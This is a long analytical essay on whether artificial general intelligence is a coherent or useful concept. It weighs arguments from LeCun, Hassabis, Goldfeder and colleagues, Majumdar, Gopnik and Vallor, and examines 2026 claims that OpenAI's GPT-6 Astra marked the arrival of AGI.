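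Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence avoids the theorem in the same way, by giving simpler problems more weight. Real-world problems are also not a uniform sample of all possible problems, because objects stay where people leave them, causes come before effects, and most things change gradually. A learner that relies on such regularities can do well on many real problems, but it will do badly on problems that rarely come up. How well a single learner can do across real problems depends on how much structure they share, which the theorem does not specify.

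### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argues that people are specialists too. In December 2025, he told the podcast The Information Bottleneck that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said people designed the concept to describe human-level intelligence, and that the apparent generality of human intelligence is "simply an illusion".

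LeCun has supported this view with a count. Imagine a brain with a million inputs, each either on or off, that has to say whether some pattern is present. With only three inputs there would be 8 combinations and 256 different ways of answering yes or no to all of them. With a million inputs there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ combinations, a number with 301,030 digits, and

$$2^{\,2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

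ways of answering. Each way of answering is a different function, and the part of the brain that handles vision can compute only a minute fraction of them. LeCun adds that people don't notice this because they can't imagine the tasks they can't understand.

The count is correct, but it applies to every finite thing. If a brain could store a million billion bits (a figure chosen only for illustration), it could represent at most $2^{10^{15}}$ functions, a negligible fraction of the total. The fraction is also negligible for the largest data center and for a thermostat. A measure that puts all three at practically zero can't show that people are narrow compared with anything else. Nearly all of the missing functions also have no pattern, like the shopkeeper's coin tosses, so computing one would require a table with more entries than there are atoms in the visible universe.

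Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialize somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also argued that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealized computers that can run any program. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

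The appeal to Turing machines has the same weakness as Deutsch's argument from universality. A machine that can run any program can't necessarily learn every subject. Even a Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s, could run any program if it had enough memory.

Hassabis's other argument is better. He pointed out that human brains evolved for hunting and gathering but have produced chess, science and the Boeing 747. Those achievements are evidence of what people can learn in the time they actually have.

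### Is the human mind specialized?

LeCun and three coauthors answered Hassabis in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if the brain were approximately a Turing machine, which they call far from obvious, its limited memory, time and attention would let it handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

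Goldfeder and colleagues think people call human intelligence general for two reasons. An educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, walking and thinking abstractly. People can also train for nearly any occupation, from plumbing to mathematics. The researchers consider both reasons circular, because people who give them define generality by what humans do and then use humans as the example of it.

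Their favorite example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever. A modern programmer can fairly easily write a program that plays far better than Carlsen, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun explained on the podcast that computers have the advantage because exploring a large tree of possible moves takes speed and memory that brains don't have. People are also poor at echolocation, which many animals use to find their way.

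Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers and vice versa, supports the same conclusion. People find walking easy and chess hard, yet computers mastered chess long before robots could walk reliably. Goldfeder and colleagues explain that evolution made people good at whatever was critical for survival, so people can tell little about how hard a task is from how hard it feels.

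All this shows that people have gaps and that specialists can beat them. But performing worse than a specialist at one task doesn't make someone less general. A decathlete loses to a sprinter in the sprint and to a javelin thrower in the javelin but is more versatile than either. Carlsen can also cook, argue and learn a language, which the best chess program can't.

Goldfeder and colleagues claim that people adapt well only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". This is harder to accept, because people do calculus and land aircraft, and nobody evolved to do either. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that pilots and mathematicians reuse older abilities such as spatial reasoning. They surely do, but reusing an ability for something it did not evolve for is much of what people mean by general intelligence.

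Togelius offers a more persuasive reason to doubt that human intelligence is as broad as it seems. People have built a world where they can handle most of the mental challenges they face, a process he calls civilization. Forms, road signs and keyboards all suit human eyes, hands and memories. Judging people's intelligence by how well they cope in this world makes it look more general than it is. This bias matters less when deciding whether a machine can do people's jobs, because those jobs are part of the same world.

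### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that AI researchers should give up AGI as a goal. They argue that a useful definition must be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and that every well-known definition of AGI fails at least one of these tests.

| Definition | Objection by Goldfeder and colleagues | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Not feasible, because no finite system can be strong in every computable environment | It is a scale, so a system doesn't have to reach the top |
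| Broad range at human level or above (Morris and colleagues) | Not feasible with finite resources | It requires a wide range of tasks, not all of them |
| Matching a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not consistent, because human thinking isn't general | The test would be the same under another name |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Not consistent, because Chollet calls people general only "in a limited sense" | Generality can have degrees |
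| Outperforming people at most paid work (OpenAI) | Not consistent, because it covers only some tasks, and not assessable, because the list keeps growing | Users can fix the list of tasks at a stated date |

The charge of inconsistency depends on reading "general" as "unlimited", which isn't how the word has to be used in ordinary English. A general store sells more kinds of goods than a shoe shop, but it doesn't sell everything. Anticipating the objection that they are arguing about a word, Goldfeder and colleagues answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that a goal based on imitating people would leave out valuable things people can't do. That is a fair criticism of using people as the target, but it doesn't make the definitions inconsistent.

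The feasibility argument is partly about resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This point would be decisive only if nothing learned on one task transferred to another.

Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialized systems to outperform general ones in practice. Training one model on many tasks can make it worse at some of them, an effect called negative transfer. AlphaFold became so good at predicting protein shapes because its designers built and trained it for that alone. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that also had to fold laundry would probably predict protein shapes less accurately. They accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. But they think future designers will still gain by building systems specifically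 for proteins, even if they may need to know less about proteins themselves.

This argument is persuasive for a task as valuable as protein folding, but less so for office work, which includes thousands of tasks too rare to justify a specialized system for each. Goldfeder and colleagues also make an exception for a system that "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different questions to different parts of the model. Some large models already work this way. The advantages of specialization are not an argument against building a general system if that system can contain specialists.

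They propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills, so the system doesn't have to start with any particular skill.

SAI doesn't require a system to have already mastered an endless list of tasks, and it allows for abilities unlike ours. But a system that could learn to beat people at every human task would be the most general system ever built. SAI is broader than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work, and it uses human performance as its threshold even though Goldfeder and colleagues reject human baselines as a guide to progress. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but his formula also counts the skill a system reaches and the knowledge it started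 with. Measuring speed alone could favor a system that learns quickly but never gets very good.

Measured speed also depends on the choice of tasks. Suppose system A learns a new game in 1 hour and a new language in 50, while system B takes 10 hours for a game and 20 for a language. If half the tasks are games, B is faster, averaging 15 hours against 25.5. If 90% are games, A is faster, averaging 5.9 hours against 11. The definition excludes useless tasks but leaves "utility" undefined, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that the choice between economic value, social agreement and other standards is largely separate from their argument. But that choice can change which system scores higher, much as the choice of reference machine can for universal intelligence.

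### Is generality relative?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this dependence on the choice of tasks into a formal theory. He treats "is AGI" as an incomplete phrase, like "is to the left of". The complete version is

$$\text{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

Here $A$ is the agent, $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of tasks, $\mu$ is how often each task comes up, $\Pi$ is the scoring rule, and $B$ is a budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tools. An agent is AGI in this sense if it meets nine conditions. It must succeed at most tasks, learn new ones quickly, benefit from experience with earlier ones, combine its skills and cope with small changes. It must also pursue goals on its own, use tools well, judge its chances of success accurately and respect constraints.

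Majumdar proves that the same agent can count as AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. In the proof, an agent that does one task well and another badly can pass if only the first task comes up, but fails if only the second does. Requiring an agent to pass under every possible mix would mean judging it by its worst task, because one of the mixes contains nothing else, and no person would pass that test.

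This conclusion follows almost directly from Majumdar's definition, but it is still a useful reminder that anyone who claims a system is AGI should specify which tasks the claim covers and how much each one counts.

He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make an agent lose its status, but his theorem covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate. The claim is right only for an agent that is already at the limit. Suppose an agent may fail 5% of tasks and now fails 1%. If tasks it can't do replace 2% of the old mix, it will fail about 3% and still pass. It would exceed the limit only if they replaced just over 4%. Another theorem, about coping with changes to the tasks themselves, has a similar flaw. It treats any chance of serious damage, however small, as breaking a guarantee that explicitly allows some failures.

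### Can anyone test for it?

Majumdar shows that no program can read any agent's code and always decide correctly whether the agent is AGI, even when the tasks are fixed. The result rests on Rice's theorem, which rules out such a checker for almost any fact about what programs do.

Suppose the checker existed. For any program P, somebody could write an agent that runs P and then, if P stops, behaves exactly like an AGI. If P never stops, the agent never does anything useful. Checking whether this agent is an AGI would also determine whether P stops, and Turing proved that no general method can do that.

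The result therefore concerns a checker that works for every possible agent, including agents written to defeat it, and never makes a mistake or answers "don't know". The proof also fits poorly with Majumdar's requirement that agents stay within a budget. If each task has a time limit, an agent still running P when time runs out has failed, and the tester can see this. If the number of tasks is also finite, a tester could in principle run them all.

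Ordinary testing doesn't need an infallible checker. Rice's theorem also applies to whether a program sorts lists correctly, yet programmers routinely test sorting programs. If a system passes all 300 tasks drawn at random from a stated mix, a tester can be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of the tasks in that mix.

One of Majumdar's own theorems is helpful here. It limits the expected gap between an agent's scores on the tasks it practiced on and its scores on new tasks from the same mix:

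$$\text{expected gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of practice tasks and $I$ is how much information the trained agent carries about those particular tasks. If $I$ is 2, the gap is at most 0.2 with 100 tasks and 0.02 with 10,000, on a scale from 0 to 1. Majumdar presents the formula as a limit on what finite practice can establish. It also means that an agent that learned general lessons instead of memorizing its practice tasks will, on average, do about as well on new tasks of the same kind.

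The formula and the 300-task test both depend on drawing the test tasks from the mix that the system will actually be given. This is where the relativity argument matters in practice. Models that beat professionals on GDPval's tidy assignments could still fall short on the real work of Epoch AI's staff, because the tasks are different.

Majumdar also concludes that plans for an AI to improve itself are "ill-posed" if they rely on the AI certifying that it, or its successor, is AGI. This is a problem only for plans that require certainty. When engineers can't prove a program correct, they still improve it by testing each new version against the old one, and an AI system could do the same.

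### More general, without being fully general

People can often compare two systems without agreeing on exactly how much each task should count. If one system does at least as well as the other at every task, it scores at least as high under any weighting. If each is better at some tasks, the ranking can depend on the weighting, but sometimes only an extreme weighting would change it.

Suppose a chess program scores 1 at chess and 0 at everything else, while a person scores 0 at chess relative to the program and 0.8 at everything else. If $w$ is the share of tasks that involve chess, the program scores $w$ overall and the person scores $0.8(1-w)$. The program scores higher only if chess makes up more than 44% of all tasks. Majumdar is right that the ranking depends on the mix of tasks, but the person is more general under any mix that resembles ordinary life.

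Two language models with different strengths might be much closer, and a small change to the mix could then reverse their order. Generality therefore has useful degrees, but some pairs of systems have no definite order.

### Abilities that work against each other

Gopnik objects that some mental abilities work against each other, as fast learning and long-term planning do in young children. She told Scientific American that similar limits apply to machines, and called AGI "a very good marketing slogan".

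People who do well at one kind of mental test usually do well at others, which suggests that abilities don't always work against each other. Many psychologists explain this pattern by the *g* factor. The pattern doesn't prove that *g* is a single thing in the brain, since many tests may draw on overlapping abilities. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objects that intelligence tests reflect the culture and conditions of their time. Togelius similarly says that *g* comes from a particular collection of tests and that different tests would give a different measure.

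Lupyan points out that high-school students now pass calculus courses that would have been out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, although today's students aren't necessarily more intelligent. This is a good argument against treating a test score as a fixed quantity of intelligence. But it also suggests that much the same kind of mind can learn either farming or calculus, depending on what its society teaches, which is a considerable degree of generality.

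Gopnik's conflict between learning and planning is still real, because a mind that keeps changing will find it harder to stick to a plan. A machine may be able to reduce this conflict in ways a child can't, for example by running one copy that learns and another that stays fixed and carries out the plan. But this would take more computing and extra work to keep the two copies consistent. Her argument is a reason to expect every general system to make compromises, and so to do worse than specialists at some tasks, but it doesn't show that all systems are equally narrow.

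### Phlogiston and word processors

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, makes a more basic criticism. In a Bluesky post in October 2025, she compared general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. She called it "an outmoded scientific concept that does not refer to anything real", and said that a richer scientific account could explain anything the concept once explained. Chemists dropped phlogiston when they learned that burning things combine with oxygen. In Vallor's view, scientists have likewise replaced general intelligence with separate capabilities, and researchers should study the ones that interest them.

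*AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a 4gravitons blog post about Vallor's comparison, accepts much of it as a point about science. Computers differ in memory, speed, data and methods, and no rule of thumb works for every problem. But the post argues that AGI can still make sense as a kind of product, as "word processor" does. Processing words isn't a single scientific capability. Typewriters did part of the job long before computers, and people still earn a living by writing. Yet everybody knows what a word processor is, and the technology transformed offices without taking over everything a secretary did. AGI could likewise name a machine that handles enough intellectual tasks for employers to use it instead of hiring people.

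Vallor's argument does count against explaining a machine's success by saying that it has general intelligence, since that explains no more than phlogiston did. But a term that only describes what a machine can do doesn't depend on that explanation. People were right to call things flammable even when they explained burning by phlogiston, and they still use the word today.

Togelius tried to write an economic definition of this kind and then rejected it. He defined AGI as a system that can do about 90% of economically important tasks, apart from physical ones, with little instruction and as quickly, cheaply and well as an average professional. He objected that the list of important tasks keeps changing, which is also a problem for OpenAI's charter. He concluded that, taken literally, his definition implies that civilization has reached AGI several times, for instance when printing replaced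 the monks who copied books by hand. This seems exaggerated, because the printing press took over one kind of intellectual work, not 90% of all of it.

He objects that if a list of tasks fixed at one date defined AGI, the term would mean something else a year later, and that nobody could check a claim about all future tasks without waiting decades. But a dated list that changes from time to time seems tolerable. Statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods that they update as people's habits change, and people still treat inflation as a meaningful concept.

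The economic meaning of AGI gives less support to predictions about what comes after it. A machine that replaced most office workers would be able to do a particular set of human tasks. 4gravitons notes that we can't simply extend the idea of general intelligence to any future machine, which limits what "superintelligence" could mean. Success at office jobs would be some evidence that a system could learn other things, but each further claim, such as that it could design a better version of itself, would need its own evidence.

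## Has AGI already been built?

Some people think AGI already exists, but they disagree about when it arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University said in 2023 that it already existed. Four researchers made the same claim in *Nature* in February 2026, and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia made it that September. AI systems improved enormously between the first claim and the last, so these people can't all have meant the same achievement.

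### The argument from language

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their case on the large language models of 2023, which could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. The set of things people can ask of such a system then "becomes open-ended", he said.

In people, language is separate from reasoning. Someone with brain damage may lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do math, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean division. They can also call on other programs to make up for their weaknesses.

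Agüera y Arcas's argument is convincing about the range of tasks a model will attempt, but not about how well it does them. Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of models Emerging AGI, roughly the level of an unskilled person. Their view of what those models could do hardly differs from his. But few people who worry about AGI taking their jobs are thinking of a system that weak.

The *Nature* comment, by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, sets a higher standard. As quoted by treeofwoe in *Well, That Happened Fast*, it starts from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and concludes that "the long-standing problem of creating AGI has been solved". Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence, and they compare machines with individual people, none of whom can do everything. A nurse who can't program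 or speak Chinese still has general intelligence, so a few gaps shouldn't disqualify a machine either.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects AGI to match the best specialist in every field. The best AI system of that month failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but most adults would also fail to animate a 3D model of earbuds. The reply is a weaker defense of the AI agent that invented footnotes while copying an article for Epoch AI, because nearly any office worker can copy an article. "Almost all cognitive tasks" should also include learning a new job over several months, which no system had shown it could do.

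Others have announced AGI by looser standards. The investment firm Sequoia Capital called agents that can work for long periods "functionally AGI" about two weeks before the *Nature* comment, while admitting that the definition was "elusive". TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (2026) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen dates AGI to early 2026. He says that 99% of the time, AI gives him a better answer than almost any expert he has access to. But answering questions is only part of what experts do.

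Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that the first of four stages of AGI has begun. At this stage, a system carries out related tasks over several days, but only within a specific domain and under close supervision. Restricting AGI to one domain removes most of the meaning of "general", and a system that needs close supervision does not meet the requirement in OpenAI's charter that AGI be "highly autonomous".

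### Brockman and Huang

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to Astra.

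Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He thought Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

Brockman was giving his own opinion. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. He reads Brockman's remark as a claim about history, like saying that the smartphone era began with a phone that lacked many later features. AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, quotes a stronger remark, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and credits it to the Stratechery interview. The published transcript doesn't contain that sentence,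 so Brockman may have said it somewhere else.

Brockman did give some reasons. He told Stratechery that earlier models needed a custom connection to each piece of software, whereas Astra can work through the screen as a person does. OpenAI had also spent much of the year writing instructions to show its models how the company likes things done, but many of these now make Astra's work worse because it finds better methods by itself. If this is right, Astra is closer than earlier models to a drop-in remote worker. But Brockman was promoting his own company's product, and Astra failed more than a quarter of the tasks in a test of computer use, according to OpenAI's own figures.

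A few days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is OpenAI's preferred computing hardware supplier, so Huang also had a commercial interest. AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Nobody can therefore prove either of them wrong, and their statements add little to the evidence about Astra.

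### Tests that nobody had run

On September 10, AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. These include Turing's imitation game, Wozniak's coffee test and the Employment Test, in which machines have to do the jobs people are paid to do. Astra had scores in areas including reasoning, software engineering, science and professional work, but AGI Society found that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the proposed dimensions. AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game.

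It also had only earlier evidence for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something that its designers can't explain from its design. This test suits older programs better than language models, because the designers of a large neural network can seldom explain in detail why it wrote one sentence rather than another, so even a dull poem might pass.

Huang declared the arrival of AGI before anyone could have checked Astra against many of the proposed tests. AGI Society published its report a week after the launch, and a serious employment test would take months, so the missing results don't suggest that Astra would have failed.

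AGI Society also warns against giving one system credit for another's work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalize and verify it. The charter definition uses the word "systems", so OpenAI could perhaps count the two together, but Huang's claim was about Astra.

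Gary Marcus answered Huang by citing a test of ten very different tasks that he had devised with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. The tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film, learning a new video game within hours, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight or more as strong evidence that a system's intelligence is general.

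Three of the ten tasks are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel. The other seven tasks aren't enough to pass, so a system has to succeed at one or more of these three. Hardly anyone could do that, so a machine could match an ordinary person and still fail. The test's great advantage is that Marcus and Brundage fixed it in advance, so neither side can move the threshold after seeing the results.

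Astra has shown some of the ability that two of the tasks require, by learning the games in ARC-AGI-3 and by helping to formalize the Navier–Stokes proof. But the games are much simpler than most commercial ones, and one proof doesn't show that Astra could formalize any proof in the literature.

### Uneven ability

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, objected to the idea that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities. He told Information Age he was very confident that someone could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at".

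Astra's results are uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but the company's figure for automating business workflows is 41.4%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents.

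Live Science also reports that the two models tied at 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and that two competitors did better. But when Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3 of the index on September 7, Astra shared first place with Claude Fable 5.1. An uneven system can easily move up or down a ranking when the mix of tests changes.

A single trivial failure would refute the claim that Astra matches people at everything, but the common definition of AGI requires only that it match them at the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Walsh's objection would be much stronger if someone found many ordinary tasks that nearly everyone can do but Astra can't, especially tasks that come up often at work.

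A failure can also be misleading. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns that a test-taker may seem stupid because the procedure is unfamiliar or the material is hard for it to perceive. Success can mislead too, as with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to nonverbal cues. A model may reason better than its score suggests if it has trouble seeing a diagram, or worse if it has practiced on similar questions.

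### Learning and creativity

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to take in the entire internet or use vast amounts of computing power for the simplest query. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in twenty years. A model trained on ten trillion words has seen about 45,000 times as many.

Bach is right that this is inefficient, although the model also learns about far more subjects than any person. But he wants a system that is more compact than a person, has read far less and still learns and reasons much better. No human could meet that standard, so Bach seems to mean something well beyond AGI in the usual sense.

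Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it still lacks a creative spark. This counts against Astra being a full AGI in Legg's sense, but much less against it being a minimal AGI, because most people never produce a new scientific theory either.

The lack of lasting learning seems a more serious objection, because ordinary people learn all the time. Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether AGI requires a model that keeps learning, or whether writing things down is enough. Brockman cares whether the system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and considers the method a detail. He said that letting a model keep notes had worked far better than anyone would have expected. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't count such notes as memory.

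### What the definitions imply about Astra

The following table shows whether GPT-6 Astra meets each of the main definitions of AGI. The answers are judgments based on incomplete evidence, and several could change with one good experiment.

| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Suggested verdict | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Attempts almost any request made in words | AGI, as were the models of 2023 | How well it does unusual tasks |
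| Nearly all cognitive tasks an ordinary person can do (Chen and colleagues; similar to Legg's minimal AGI) | Excellent at mathematics, less reliable at using a computer | Arguable | A fair sample of everyday tasks |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | None | No verdict possible | Astra's score and a person's |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Beat the human baseline on 96% of levels in unfamiliar games | Not shown | Other skills, and the effect of earlier training |
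| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Strong but uneven results across many fields | At least Emerging, perhaps Competent | Its percentile among skilled adults on most tasks |
| Ten mental domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Relies on notes for long-term memory | Probably not AGI | Its scores in the ten domains |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Acceptable work on 20.8% of freelance projects | Not AGI | Most occupations, including physical ones |
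| Expert at nearly all non-physical work, including projects lasting months (METR) | Met about 65% of the requirements in Epoch AI's workplace tests | Not AGI | Projects lasting months |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Partial evidence on two | Not shown | Most of the tasks |

Astra clearly qualifies only under the definition that requires a system to handle a wide range of tasks but not to perform them especially well. It most clearly fails the work-based definitions, because people have tested it on real jobs and it often fell short. Those tests cover a small part of the economy, but Astra would have to do far better on the rest to meet OpenAI's standard. For the definitions in the middle of the table, the answer depends mostly on tests that nobody has published.

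### Newer models and claims of superintelligence

By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google had released Gemini Neon. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and continued to use mostly Claude Opus 5.5. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said on November 30 that AGI remained the company's guiding ambition, so he presumably doesn't think DeepMind has already built it.

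Others had begun to talk about superintelligence. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that he developed it with Claude over about six weeks. The proof was originally about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The organization behind Lean and a partner group certified it the next day. Traditional peer review takes longer, however, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as open in late November.

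Elon Musk said the proof showed that superintelligence had arrived. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called it the beginning of a significant change. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports that he argued AI now exceeds the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field. He thought models that fell short elsewhere lacked specialized knowledge and context, not raw intelligence.

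The proof is strong evidence that AI systems can do more than repeat what people have already worked out, but it is weaker evidence of general ability. A computer can check a proof, so a system can discard its failed attempts without human help, but no program can reliably tell whether a letter will calm an angry client. Wang also concedes a good deal, because knowledge and context are much of what employers pay for. *AI #196*, by thezvi, celebrates the Riemann proof but also calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

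It is also unclear how much credit should go to the AI. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) describes an Anthropic employee's claim to have solved the problem "using an AI tool". VentureBeat adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

Yann LeCun answered Musk that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of training data and still no car that can drive itself everywhere (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). One reader replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. Chollet's formula partly supports this reply, since it counts prior knowledge as well as practice. But 17 years is only about 150,000 hours, so the comparison still strongly favors the teenager. Driving is also physical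 work, which most definitions of AGI leave out, so LeCun's example is a better objection to superintelligence than to AGI.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word

One way to sort these disputes is by whether the two sides expect different results from the same experiment. Agüera y Arcas and Bach probably don't. Both know that language models handle an enormous range of requests but need far more text than a person does. Agüera y Arcas cares more about the range and Bach about the efficiency, so another benchmark score is unlikely to make them agree.

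Marcus and Brockman also agree on more than their public positions suggest. In the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, the user gleem quotes Marcus as calling Astra "pretty impressive" and saying that multiple reports suggest it is a genuine advance. Marcus still doesn't consider it AGI.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to withhold a verdict, but it isn't evidence that Astra falls short, since the same argument would apply to a machine that could do every job in the world.

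Walsh's prediction, on the other hand, can be tested by anyone with access to Astra, by giving it tasks that eight-year-olds find easy and counting the failures. The dispute over notes can be partly tested too. An employer could give Astra and a new employee the same job for six months. If Astra did as well as the employee, Hendrycks and colleagues would have to give up their claim that notes fail on long tasks, though they could still refuse to call the notes a memory.

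## Is AGI a useful goal, or should the term be dropped?

Johnson declined to judge Astra on the grounds that no definition of AGI is stable enough. If she is right, the problem goes well beyond one model, since companies raise money to build AGI and governments plan for its arrival. Some critics want researchers to stop aiming at AGI, and others want everybody to stop using the term. These proposals are separate, because a term can be too vague to test but still be understood. For example, no hospital could run a trial of whether a drug leads to "a good life", yet people know roughly what the phrase means.

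### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make the most detailed case against AGI as a goal. A north-star goal is a single distant aim that guides a whole field. The 16 researchers, from universities, institutes and companies including Google, argue that talk of AGI worsens six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals.

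Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call one trap the illusion of consensus, in which a shared word hides a disagreement. For example, a university, a software company and a ministry might jointly fund an AGI center. The university wants a machine that learns from very few examples, the company wants one that does office work, and the ministry wants one that makes scientific discoveries. They may not notice that their goals differ until they have to decide what to build. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to hiding such disputes, not to using disputed terms. They cite work that considers the dispute over "privacy" healthy because it lets the idea adapt to new technology, and they credit Morris and colleagues with bringing the dispute over AGI into the open.

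Another trap is supercharging bad science. If researchers never say what would count as success, they can describe almost any result as progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a 2022 paper that treated a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". Hardly any result could refute such a claim unless researchers define in advance what a model must do to count as imagining. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that researchers often explore without a definite hypothesis and then write up the results as if they had tested one.

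Researchers fall into the trap of presuming value-neutrality when they treat a choice that depends on values as purely technical. The example is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which supports the criticism because it depends on the choice of reference machine.

The goal lottery is the trap of adopting a goal because of luck or incentives instead of merit. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades while industry invested in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. Deep learning recovered in the 2010s largely because chips that suited it became widely available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think incentives also favor OpenAI's charter definition, which reduces scientific and social questions to economic value. They are wary of the ARC-AGI tests too, because heavy publicity encourages companies to compete for the top score.

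A developer who calls a system "general" can put off deciding what it is for. This is generality debt, named after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, such as handling many tasks, handling many kinds of data, and coping with data that wasn't in the system's training set. They cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, critics of the AGI movement, who object that engineers can't easily test a system under standard operating conditions if its makers advertise it for every environment.

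The remaining trap, normalized exclusion, is leaving out people who should help choose the goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite image-recognition software that misclassified Black people as gorillas, an error they say persisted more than eight years after its discovery. They argue that AGI makes such exclusion worse because its supporters promise a system for everyone, while the few companies that can afford the computing power decide what it will be like.

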